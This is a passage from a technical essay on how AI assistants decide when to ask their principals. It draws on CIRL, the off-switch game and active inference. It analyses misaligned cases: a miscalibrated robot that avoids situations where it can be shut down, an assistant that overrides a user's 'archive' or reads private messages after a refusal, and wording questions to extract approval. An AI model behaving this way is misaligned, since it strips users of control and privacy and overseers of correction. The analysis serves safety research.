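Park and colleagues then applied their approach to data on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. A tool had to work out which two each person liked best, and each question cost 0.3 of a wrong guess. Information gain determined the order of the questions, and the effect on users' utility determined how many to ask. Four questions gave the highest average utility. When the researchers gave more weight to the users who were served worst, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. (This doesn't hold in general. In their theoretical model, where a question costs as much as a mistake, a strong enough concern for the worst-off users eventually makes it best to ask nothing.)

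Looking only one question ahead can also keep a tool from asking useful questions. In the sushi data, average utility rose above the level for asking nothing only with the third question, so a tool that calculated the decision value of one question at a time would have asked none.

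## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: asking because it helps the person

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) treats the person and a machine as two players in a game, whereas in most elicitation systems the person only answers questions. The machine's reward is how well things turn out for the person. This reward has no term for curiosity, but the machine still has a reason to ask a question when the answer is likely to lead to a better result.

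### How the game works

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's reward from their behaviour. First, the machine takes on that reward as its own, so a robot that learns that someone wants coffee in the morning would try to get coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as they would alone, which leaves no room for the person to explain a step or for the robot to ask what a button does.

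Their game has a human and a robot, which can be a piece of software. At the start, the human learns theta and the robot doesn't, although both know the prior distribution over theta and the starting state. At each step t, both players see the state of the world s, choose their actions a_H and a_R, and see what the other did. The state then changes with a probability that depends on both actions. The players share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and the best pair of strategies maximises

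E[ Σ γᵗ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) ]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the file assistant, the reward could be 1 if the folder ends up as the user wants and 0 if it doesn't. The assistant has no preference of its own for full or empty folders.

Games in which two players know different things are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other might have seen. CIRL is easier because theta is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a single imaginary coordinator can replace the two players. The coordinator sees what both players see and gives each instructions. Its instructions to the human cover everything the human might want, for example "if you want the folder archived, move one file to the archive, and otherwise delete one".

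This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard planning problem in which one agent acts without seeing the whole state. The hidden state combines the state of the world with theta, so a folder with five possible states and two possible thetas gives ten hidden states. The robot can therefore play optimally using only the current state and its belief about theta. An active inference agent also keeps such a belief, so the two designs differ mainly in how they use it to score actions.

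The coordinator finds the best joint strategy for players who could agree on it in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person to follow their part of the strategy. In practice, researchers usually fix a model of how people behave and look for the robot's best response to it, a problem that is also a POMDP.

### Asking, waiting and teaching

The assistant's gain from asking is the decision value of the answer. With a belief of 0.7 in "archive", it expects a reward of 0.7 if it acts now and 0.9 if it asks first, as before. Asking delays the reward by one step, so the 0.9 is worth 0.9γ now. If asking has no other penalty, the assistant asks when γ is above 0.78. With a belief of 0.95, it doesn't ask.

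By the same calculation, waiting can be better than asking. If the user is about to sort the first few files by hand, the assistant may learn as much by watching, without interrupting them.

A question is worth more when the assistant has more to do and would not otherwise notice its mistakes. Suppose the user wants the same thing done with ten folders. If the user won't look at them for months, one question raises the expected number of correct folders from 7 to 9. If the user's reaction to the first folder reveals theta, the assistant gets the other nine right whether or not it asks, and the question raises the expected number by only 0.2.

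The human also gains from a well-informed robot, so they have a reason to teach it. In an example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office supplies and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two staples. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

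In the best pair of strategies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that ignored the teaching motive would conclude from this that θ was exactly 0.5. This is a practical problem for any system that learns from people, because experienced users may start acting to teach the system when its model doesn't account for teaching.

In the paper's experiment on teaching, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the available time, and the robot then continued alone from a random square. The reward depended on 3 or 10 features of the grid. In one condition, the human collected as much reward as possible, which usually meant going straight to the best area and staying there. In the other, the human also chose a route that would be informative about the rest of the grid. Across 500 random reward settings, the robot did better on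 all three measures, including how much reward it later missed, after the informative demonstrations.

A follow-up varied how competent the robot expected the human to be. The robot missed the least reward when it expected the human to make some errors. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection can't tell apart the many reward settings that have the same best route.

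The results are good evidence that teaching helps in this model. But no real people took part, and the results don't test asking because the robot could only watch.

### Better timing, and a much larger game

A designer could instead have the machine learn the reward in a separate phase, by asking questions, and then maximise what it learned. Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that assistance games are better. As Garber, Subramani and colleagues summarise the argument in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a single strategy in an assistance game covers both learning the reward and acting on it, and teaching and active learning can emerge from it.

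Planning questions and actions together lets an assistant choose when to ask. Suppose the user has 20 folders, and only three contain old files. An assistant with a separate learning phase might ask about all 20 before opening any of them. One that plans jointly can look inside first, do whatever is right under every plausible theta, and ask about the three folders when the answers matter. It can also wait until the user is free, if its model includes the user's availability.

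Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with around ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in a version of the construction game Minecraft. A human and an assistant build a house together, but only the human can see the plan. Both gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake.

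A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this game. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the human's next moves, then searches through possible sequences of moves to choose what to do based on those predictions.

With this assistant, which built 27 percent of the house, a simulated human had to place or remove 158 blocks instead of 200. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate people and 4.0 for an expert human assistant. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections: when a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others.

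The assistant could not ask anything, because its only actions were to move, place a block, remove a block or do nothing. It learned theta from watching and from its own mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues propose applying the method to language models, with each message as an action and a reward that depends on whether the user's task is complete when the conversation ends. They expect this to lead to clarifying questions, whereas training on ratings of single replies discourages them. This seems plausible, but they had not yet tested it.

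They also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but warn that this could give it a reason to stop the human from building. The assistant has a reason to help because it shares the whole reward with the human.

In theory, an assistant can also learn a shared reward over many rounds. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient methods for an assistant that plays the game repeatedly and sees only the human's actions. They measure its success by "assistance regret", the gap between the total reward earned and what the best joint strategy in hindsight would have earned.

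### The off-switch game

A robot can also ask for permission, which matters more for safety than asking for information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a single round of CIRL in which the robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human, U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

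Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The robot therefore gains 0.4 by letting the human decide.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot free information about U, but only if the decision depends on U. If the human decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 0.1, and the robot would do better to act.

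### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human makes the right decision with probability r. Waiting is then worth

0.6 r − 0.4 (1 − r) = r − 0.4

which beats acting at once only if r is above 0.6. With these payoffs, a robot that thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, should wait only if r is greater than p. A robot that is 99 percent sure defers only to someone who is right more than 99 percent of the time, and one that knows the person's preferences exactly has nothing to gain by deferring to anyone.

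In some cases that is reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the advantage of waiting as

Δ = σ² E[ π′(U) ] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope, which measures how strongly the human's decision depends on U. P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the human's judgement adds. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random.

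Exaggerating the robot's uncertainty makes it less useful, although the formula might suggest making it very uncertain so that it always waits. In the simulations, the human did best when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerating it did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Later work has put these results on firmer ground. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) remodelled the game with a random draw that decides what the human is like, and also found that a confident robot has less reason to let an irrational human switch it off. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that the irrational human in that version always chooses the worse option, which real people don't do. In their own model, people sometimes confuse options of similar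 value, and the robot learns what a person wants from comparisons between options. They proved when deferring is optimal:

| | Human makes no errors | Human makes errors |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is certain of the preferences | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is never optimal |
| Robot is uncertain | Deferring is always optimal | Deferring is optimal if the human's judgement is worth more than the errors cost |

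If consulting the human carries a penalty, a robot that is certain never defers, even to someone who makes no errors. In the example above, a penalty of more than 0.4 would also remove the uncertain robot's reason to wait. In 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, a robot that learned from 30 imperfect comparisons never deferred when it kept only its single best estimate of the person's preferences.

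They also point out that people sometimes have to choose between options they can't compare, and may choose differently each time. The robot interprets this inconsistency as error, which weakens its reason to defer. A badly designed question that forces such a choice could therefore make the person seem less worth consulting.

CIRL also assumes that the person knows theta. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who doesn't know it yet and learns it by trying things, like someone choosing between unfamiliar restaurants. If the robot asks such a person early, they may give an uninformed answer, so the robot might help more by letting them try something first.

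### When the robot's model is wrong

All these results assume that the robot has the right model of the reward. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programmer has made a sign error. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, but one robot in ten calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. If θ is 1, the risky action is worth −50, but the faulty robot expects it to be worth 54.

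The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever theta is. Nothing the human tells it about theta can change its choice, so it also has no reason to obey an order to shut down. It loses 50 points in 5 percent of games, an average loss of 2.5 points per game, which is more than the 2 points it can gain in a game at best.

Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. A file assistant that gives zero probability to the user preferring "archive" would treat both the user's objection and an order to stop as mistakes.

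A hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders solved the problem in Carey's example and raised the achievable result to 0.9. But when the faulty robot could avoid the situation in which the human can give the order, it did. Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving obedience to a shutdown instruction strict priority over every other goal, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh it. *Human Control* (2023) instead lists conditions under which a CIRL agent will shut down when it should. Two of them are hard to guarantee outside a simple game, namely that the human never requests a shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows what the human has observed.

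I think the most serious objection to relying on uncertainty for safety is that the robot's model may be wrong, because people most need an off switch when the robot's design is flawed.

### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant about the proposed action. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption in a game that is also about deleting files. The user has version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant has written code that works on only one of them. The user knows the version, the assistant knows which version the code suits, and all four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

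| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks permission only for the other kind, which is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore sometimes goes ahead without permission even though the user is perfectly rational.

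Communication can solve this in two ways, each with a result worth 2. The assistant can tell the user which version the code suits and ask permission every time, or the user can tell the assistant which version they have, in which case it never needs permission. An agent that is good at asking for information may therefore have less reason to ask for approval.

Giving the human more information doesn't always help either. In a variant with three versions, the assistant always asked permission when the user could see only the first digit of the version number. When the user could see the whole number, the assistant's best strategy was to run one kind of code without asking.

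By definition, these strategies get the most reward for the human. Garber and colleagues argue that avoiding the off switch to maximise reward could still be harmful, because a reward function may not capture everything a person cares about.

### Comparing the two objectives

Wei compares expected free energy with ordinary reward maximisation. The comparison applies to CIRL because a CIRL robot also maximises expected reward in a POMDP, although Wei's analysis doesn't include a person and its agent already knows the reward.

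The benchmark is a closed-loop planner, which takes into account that it will know more later. An open-loop planner seeks the same reward but plans as if it would learn nothing. For the file assistant, with no discounting and no visible reaction from the user, a closed-loop planner values asking first at 0.9 and archiving now at 0.7. An open-loop planner values "ask, then archive" at 0.7 too, because its average belief before it hears the answer is still 0.7. If asking lowers the reward even slightly, the open-loop planner doesn't ask, and earns almost 0.2 less on average than the closed-loop planner.

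The usual active inference agent also plans in an open loop, but the epistemic term credits the question with 0.316 nats, so it asks. Wei shows that what open-loop planning misses at each step is at most

R_max / (1 − γ) × √(2 I)

where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute terms and I is the expected information gain. An uninformative observation costs the open-loop planner nothing, so a bonus for information is a sensible way to make up some of the loss.

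The main theorem limits each agent's regret, the reward it misses compared with the closed-loop planner:

Open loop: regret ≤ E + K γ R_max Ī / (1 − γ)²

Expected free energy: regret ≤ E + K γ R_max Ī / (1 − γ)² − K Ī / (1 − γ)

Ī is the average information gain under the best policy. K grows as the agents' behavior moves further from the best policy, and E covers other errors in their choices. The last term is the improvement from epistemic value. With R_max at 1, it removes one ninth of the part of the limit that comes from information when γ is 0.9, but only one ninety-ninth when γ is 0.99.

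The theorem needs strong assumptions. Every step must bring an expected information gain of at least 2 nats, but a yes-or-no answer can carry at most 0.69. A question would need at least eight possible answers to reach 2 nats. Wei also assumes that, by one measure, the active inference agent's choices are no further from the best policy than the open-loop planner's, which is close to assuming part of the conclusion. A lower limit on regret also doesn't prove that the regret itself is lower. The theorem explains why an epistemic term can help, but it has little bearing on an assistant asking a person a few simple questions.

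Sharpening the agent's preferences by a factor λ, the preference temperature, reduces the weight on information to 1/λ. A designer can't choose one λ that makes the epistemic term equal the question's decision value at every belief. For the file assistant, the two would be equal at λ = 0.92 if its belief is 0.5, and at λ = 1.58 if its belief is 0.7. If its belief is 0.95, the question has no decision value, so no finite λ would make them equal.

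Wei's warning that information can distract an agent from its task has a mathematical basis. An ordinary reward maximiser does at least as well, on average, when it is more certain. But greater certainty also leaves an agent with less information to gain. Wei therefore has to assume that each observation adds more reward than it removes in remaining epistemic value.

The two designs can come close to each other. If an active inference agent plans recursively, has preferences that depend on theta, and has a very large λ, it is nearly a CIRL robot with a fixed model of the human. In their usual forms, they differ as follows:

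| | Active inference | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Whose reward | The agent's own prior preferences, unless the designer ties them to theta | The person's |
| Why ask | The answer is informative, and may also lead to preferred observations | The answer may lead to a better result for the person |
| When asking stops | When information gain and any pragmatic benefit no longer cover the cost | When no answer would improve the result enough to cover the cost, even if theta is still uncertain |
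| What the human does | Gives answers that depend on theta, as the designer's model specifies | Knows theta and acts to increase the shared reward, which can include teaching |

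## When the agent gets its information elsewhere

An agent can learn about theta without asking the principal, and the epistemic term rewards any observation that depends on theta, whatever its source. The file assistant could read the user's old messages, watch how they handle other folders, ask a colleague or another AI model, simulate the user, or archive the folder and wait for a reaction. Da Costa and colleagues want agents to infer other people's models of the world, and asking a question is only one way to do that. A CIRL assistant, too, would use another source if it led to a better result for the person.

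### Reading the messages first

Suppose the assistant can search the user's old messages, which point to the right option 80 percent of the time. The search carries a weighted penalty of 0.01 nats, and a question carries one of 0.2 nats because it interrupts the user. If the assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to "archive", the expected information gain is 0.164 nats from the messages and 0.316 nats from the question. Subtracting the penalties leaves 0.154 nats for the search and 0.116 nats for the question, so the assistant reads the messages first.

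It then applies the stopping rule described earlier to the question. If the messages and the user's answer go wrong independently of each other, the results are:

| | Probability | Belief in "archive" | Value of asking (nats) | Does it ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages favour archiving | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.142 | No |
| Messages favour deletion | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.346 | Yes |

In 62 percent of cases, the assistant archives the folder without asking the user. It asks only when the messages contradict what it already believed.

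An assistant that plans ahead still reads the messages first. Reading first and then asking if necessary is worth 0.209 nats in total, compared with 0.173 for asking first. An assistant that asked first would still read the messages afterwards, whatever the user said, because the penalty for searching is so small.

The messages have an even greater advantage when the agent's budget is limited. Dutta and colleagues show that an agent spending a fixed budget in small steps should rank its options by information per unit of cost. The messages yield about 16 nats per unit of weighted cost, while the question yields only 1.6.

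### What pushes the agent away from the principal

Let r be what the records say. The agent goes to the records first when

I(θ; r) − λ c(r) > I(θ; a | q) − λ c(q)

and it asks the principal afterwards only if

I(θ; a | q, r) > λ c(q)

where the left side is the information that the answer would add to the records.

Any drawback of asking, including the time spent waiting for a reply, counts against asking the principal. Noise does too. If the user's answers were only 80 percent reliable, asking would no longer be worthwhile. Rich records also make asking less valuable. After two independent messages in favour of archiving, the value of a question falls to 0.044 nats.

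Asking is also worth less when the sources overlap. Suppose that half the time the user answers by repeating what they wrote in the messages, without reconsidering it. If the messages favour deletion, the value of asking is 0.118 nats instead of 0.346, and the assistant never asks.

That is reasonable if the overlap is real, but an agent can also fail to notice overlap. An email thread might quote the same message three times. If the assistant counts the copies as independent evidence for archiving, its belief rises to 99.3 percent and a question seems worth only 0.012 nats, so it has almost no epistemic reason left to ask even though it has read only one message.

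### Preferences in what people leave behind

An agent can learn people's preferences without asking in several ways. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In one example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase on the way. Since the vase is still intact, the robot can infer that Alice has been taking care not to break it.

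Their algorithm considers everything Alice could have done before the robot arrived. For each candidate theta, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in the state the robot sees, s₀:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past, s₀ | θ)

It then chooses the theta that makes this state most likely. In small simulated worlds, the robot avoided the vase. It also picked apples without being told to after seeing apples in a basket. Shah and colleagues gave the robot a correct model of how each world worked and a hand-written list of features that Alice might care about.

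The method failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence of her preferences, and the robot broke it. The robot's conclusions also depended on how long it assumed Alice had been there. If it assumed that she had picked only two apples in 100 steps, it concluded that she didn't care much about apples. The file assistant has the same difficulty with a folder that nobody has touched for five years, because the user could have kept it on purpose or forgotten about it.

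An assistant can learn more about a user's preferences by watching them make decisions than by looking at the results. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how an observer can infer the way a person weighs one type of mistake against the other from their yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. If a user deletes a file only when the chance of needing it again is below 10 percent, they treat wrongly deleting a file as nine times as bad as wrongly keeping one. The assistant would learn little about that threshold from files that are obviously junk. The paper proves that preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, even if the person doesn't always decide optimally.

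Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost anything a person does as a choice that carries information about their preferences. The probability that a person makes choice c is

P(c | θ) = exp( ρ R(c; θ) ) / Σ exp( ρ R(c′; θ) )

where R(c; θ) is the reward, under theta, of the robot behaviour that c leads to. The sum runs over everything the person could have chosen, and ρ measures how reliably they choose well. The formula covers spoken instructions, pushing a robot's arm away and switching the robot off. Jeon and colleagues describe people as "leaking" such information all the time.

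They also suggest that a robot choose which type of feedback to request by expected information gain, minus the burden on the person. In their simulations, requesting demonstrations first and comparisons later worked best. A robot like this does consult people, but it weighs each request against what it can learn by watching them.

### Asking someone else

The agent can also ask a person other than the principal. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) studies a system that chooses which of several teachers to ask to compare two items. It selects the teacher whose answer it expects to most improve its estimate of the reward.

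The best teacher is often one who makes mistakes. Suppose the system knows that A is better than B but not whether the difference is 1 unit or 3. A perfect teacher picks A in both cases, so the answer gives no information about the size of the difference. A teacher who follows the formula above with ρ = 1 picks A 73 percent of the time if the difference is 1 and 95 percent if it is 3, so one answer gives about 0.05 nats. The file assistant might learn more from a slightly careless colleague than from the user about how strongly the user prefers archiving.

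The result assumes that the system has an accurate error rate for each teacher and that teachers make more mistakes when the options are close in value. A colleague who wrongly believes that the user hates clutter makes a different kind of mistake, so the system would misinterpret their answers.

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) added costs and let the system decide when to ask as well as whom. In their main example, a program recommends conferences to a PhD student whose interests it doesn't know. Each day it either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors which of two types of paper is more relevant. One professor answers at random, one is barely better than random, and one is very accurate. In simulations of 20 such problems, the program earned more reward than versions that asked for a fixed period and then stopped.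 It also did better when it could choose the professor.

The program never asks the student. Freedman and colleagues assume that all the teachers share the same values and differ only in how accurately they report them, so the professors' opinions are as good as the student's would be. In their second example, the "teachers" are COVID-19 tests with different prices and accuracies. Their method needs only a price and an accuracy for each source, so it would treat the principal like any other.

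### When the agent stops paying for answers

An agent may also stop consulting anyone. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), an agent earns rewards but sees them only if it accepts a fixed penalty each time. When it must choose repeatedly among a few options whose average rewards don't change, the best strategy is to look at its rewards for a while and then stop for good. If looking isn't worth the penalty now, it won't be later, because the agent will know no more and will have less time to use the information. The result doesn't apply to preferences that change.

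Krueger and colleagues also note that some rewards are never worth observing. If every plan passes through the same situation, as every chess game passes through the opening position, learning the reward there can't change what the agent does. They add that an agent can sometimes learn how its surroundings work without penalty and save its penalized observations of reward for later. An assistant could likewise explore the file system before it asks the user anything.

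The agent may eventually predict people's answers instead of asking for them. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that could either measure its surroundings, which reduced its reward, or rely on its own estimate of them. It relied more on the estimate as it learned. This agent wasn't learning about people, but an assistant with a good model of its user could simulate the user's answers in the same way.

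An answer that the agent simulates from its own beliefs provides no information gain about theta. If the file assistant treated a simulated "archive" as a real answer, its belief would rise from 0.7 to 0.955 without any new evidence. Another language model could provide useful information about people in general, such as how often they regret deleting files, but it can't determine what this user wants without evidence about this user.

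Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, propose a predictor that uses few resources to decide whether each more demanding step, such as a tool call, is worth taking. If only one in five possible steps is useful and all use the same resources, a perfect predictor would cut resource use to about a fifth. A designer could use the same predictor to decide when the system should ask the user a question. But the predictor learns from the steps the system takes, so if it wrongly rates questions as useless, the system won't ask them and the predictor won't get the answers that would correct it. Wang and colleagues accept that the system still has to explore when the predictor is uncertain.

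### Assistants that can search or ask

Some recent assistants have a simple rule for choosing between searching and asking. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the instructions to the model that writes the questions include "Do not ask about data retrievable from tools." This is sensible when the agent needs to know the size of a folder, but the rule is less clear when it needs to know what the user wants done with the folder, because a search can find relevant messages without settling what the user wants.

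Many language models search the web when they should ask the user. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, gave 11 models 211 research tasks containing 463 deliberate ambiguities. Some ambiguities were descriptions that fitted several people or products, and others were factual errors in the request. At each step, the model could search the web, ask a simulated user or answer.

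On a set of 146 ambiguities, nine of the models had these average success rates:

| What the model did | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |
| Guessed with little searching | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |

Once a search has found three films that fit the description, more searching usually can't show which one the user had in mind. When it can't, further results don't depend on theta, so their epistemic value is zero, and an agent that calculated this correctly would ask the user. The models asked fewer than one question per task on average, although each task contained about two ambiguities.

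The gap probably overstates the benefit of asking. The models chose when to ask, so the cases where they asked may have been easier, and the simulated user could give a helpful clue for every ambiguity. The tasks also had factual answers and didn't test subjective preferences. But the results do show that access to a lot of information doesn't make the principal unnecessary.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a more systematic method for choosing between asking and acting that builds on assistance games. A language model proposes several possible intentions and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to several candidate questions to estimate how much each question would improve its decision, and asks the best one only if it is worth the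 burden on the user. It learns about the user only from the real reply, not from the simulated answers.

In cooking tasks where a simulated user had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of them when it had examples of other users' preferences to draw on. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than a system that always asked.

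In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues replaced the decision value with information gain. With one of the language models they tried, this version and another based on uncertainty gave answers nearly as good as the original method's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

REVOIR also took into account that users can correct mistakes. When the simulated user could reject an answer and explain what was wrong, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and with a small language model it needed less input from the user overall. The file example shows why. If the assistant archives the folder at a belief of 0.7, it needs a correction 30 percent of the time. If the user always notices a mistake and can fully reverse it, acting first is less trouble for the user than asking, unless a correction is more than 3.3 times as much trouble as a question. This doesn't apply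 to deletion, which the user may not be able to reverse.

No real users took part in the tests, although people did check samples of the simulated users' decisions.

### What the person gains and loses

Using other sources can be good for the person. In the messages example, an assistant that reads the messages first does the right thing 90.2 percent of the time and asks in only 38 percent of cases. If it always asked and never read the messages, it would be right 90 percent of the time. The decision value of asking is also a reason to read first, because that value is zero once the messages favour archiving and the belief passes 0.9.

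Reading first spreads the mistakes less evenly, though. If the assistant always asks, it makes the wrong decision for 10 percent of users, whether they want an archive or deletion. If it reads first, it makes the wrong decision for 2 percent of those who want an archive and 28 percent of those who want deletion. People with unusual wishes lose most when an agent relies on what it already expects, as they did in Park and colleagues' model of questions.

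None of these figures includes the loss of privacy. The user's messages may contain medical news or complaints about a colleague, and the people who wrote to the user haven't agreed to let an assistant study their words. Asking about the folder reveals only what the user chooses to say. Asking also lets the user know the assistant is about to act, so they can object, ask why or change their mind, and people sometimes work out what they want only when asked.

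The epistemic term can also lead the assistant to work around a refusal. If the user doesn't want to discuss the folder, the expected information gain from asking again falls, but the gain from reading the messages stays the same. Reading them therefore becomes the better option, although the user may have meant that the assistant should drop the matter.

People often give an assistant access to their messages so that it can read them instead of repeatedly asking questions, but they usually do so for a particular purpose. A user who lets an assistant read email to schedule meetings hasn't obviously agreed to let it infer their other preferences from the same email. The information gain doesn't distinguish between these two uses.

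### An answer as evidence and as a decision

When the user says "archive", the answer is evidence about their preferences, theta, and it can also be a decision they are entitled to make. The epistemic term covers only the evidence. Messages or a colleague can supply that just as well, but they can't make the decision for the user.

The difference matters when the evidence conflicts. Suppose the assistant finds four messages favouring deletion and treats them as independent. Its belief in deletion rises from 30 to 99.1 percent. The user then says "archive", and the belief falls to 92.4 percent. If the assistant treats the answer only as evidence, it deletes the folder against the user's instruction. It would do so even if wrongly deleting were ten times as bad as wrongly archiving, because the expected loss would be 0.76 for deleting and 0.92 for archiving.

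The more an agent has learned about a person's preferences from other sources, the less weight it gives to what the person says. Reading those sources first can therefore reduce the person's influence, even if the agent asks them later.

Jeon and colleagues interpret the off switch as evidence too. If a person switches the robot off, the robot should infer that what it was about to do had a very low reward. It can then avoid the same mistake elsewhere, but this inference alone doesn't give it a reason to stay off if other evidence outweighs the signal. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

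In Shah and colleagues' method, the robot adds the reward it has inferred from its surroundings to a weighted version of the reward it was given. They acknowledge that the robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice set, and suggest that it could tell Alice about such conflicts and ask her.

The strongest reason to treat answers as evidence is that people make mistakes. In the file example, one answer in ten is wrong, and an assistant that obeyed every slip without comment wouldn't be very helpful. It could tell the user that the messages suggest deletion, ask for confirmation, and then do what the user says. The assistant would follow the confirmed answer for this folder and also treat it as evidence about what the user might want for the next one.

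### Giving the principal priority

A designer can set a higher penalty for using intrusive sources. If the penalty for searching the messages is raised from 0.01 nats to more than 0.048, the file assistant asks first. But if the user answers "delete", which contradicts the assistant's earlier belief, a search becomes worth 0.129 nats. With a penalty of 0.05, the assistant would then read the user's private messages to check that answer.

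The penalty for a search has to exceed 0.193 nats to rule it out whatever the assistant believes. If the messages were 95 percent reliable, it would have to exceed 0.495 nats. The designer therefore has to set the highest penalties for the most revealing sources, but won't always know in advance which those are. REVOIR lets users set the penalty for questions and answers, and a similar setting for their messages would give them some control. Even so, a penalty only makes a search less attractive, and an agent will still search if it has enough to learn.

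A restricted action set is firmer, because if the assistant can't open the messages, it doesn't matter how much it could learn from them. The user could then grant access to one source at a time, for a stated purpose. But this would interrupt the user more often, and it's difficult to list every source in advance. An assistant also can't avoid seeing what happens while it works, so it will always learn some things about the user without asking.

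The third option is to give the agent a direct preference for authorisation. Suppose the prior preferences assign a probability of 0.001 to deleting a folder without the user's approval. That outcome carries a penalty of 6.9 nats, while learning whether the user wants "archive" or "delete" yields at most 0.69 nats. The assistant wouldn't delete the folder without approval even if it were 99 percent sure the user wanted it deleted. It would ask the user, archive the folder or leave it alone, depending on its other preferences.

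This addresses the problem of authority more directly than the other two remedies, but the assistant now asks because its designer's rule requires approval, not out of curiosity, and it may learn almost nothing from the answer. A CIRL robot or an ordinary program could follow the same rule. Expected information gain would still help the assistant choose among the sources the user has permitted and decide what to ask when it is unsure.

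The most sensible arrangement is probably to restrict the agent's sources and require approval before any action that can't be undone. The approval requirement must be designed carefully, because a preference for observing approval rewards the agent for getting a "yes" by any means.

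## When the agent influences the answers

An assistant that prefers to hear "yes" can word its questions to get that answer. For example, it might offer to "free up some space" when it means to delete five years of old work. The user's "yes" is then poor evidence of what they want, so the last of the four conditions for useful asking fails.

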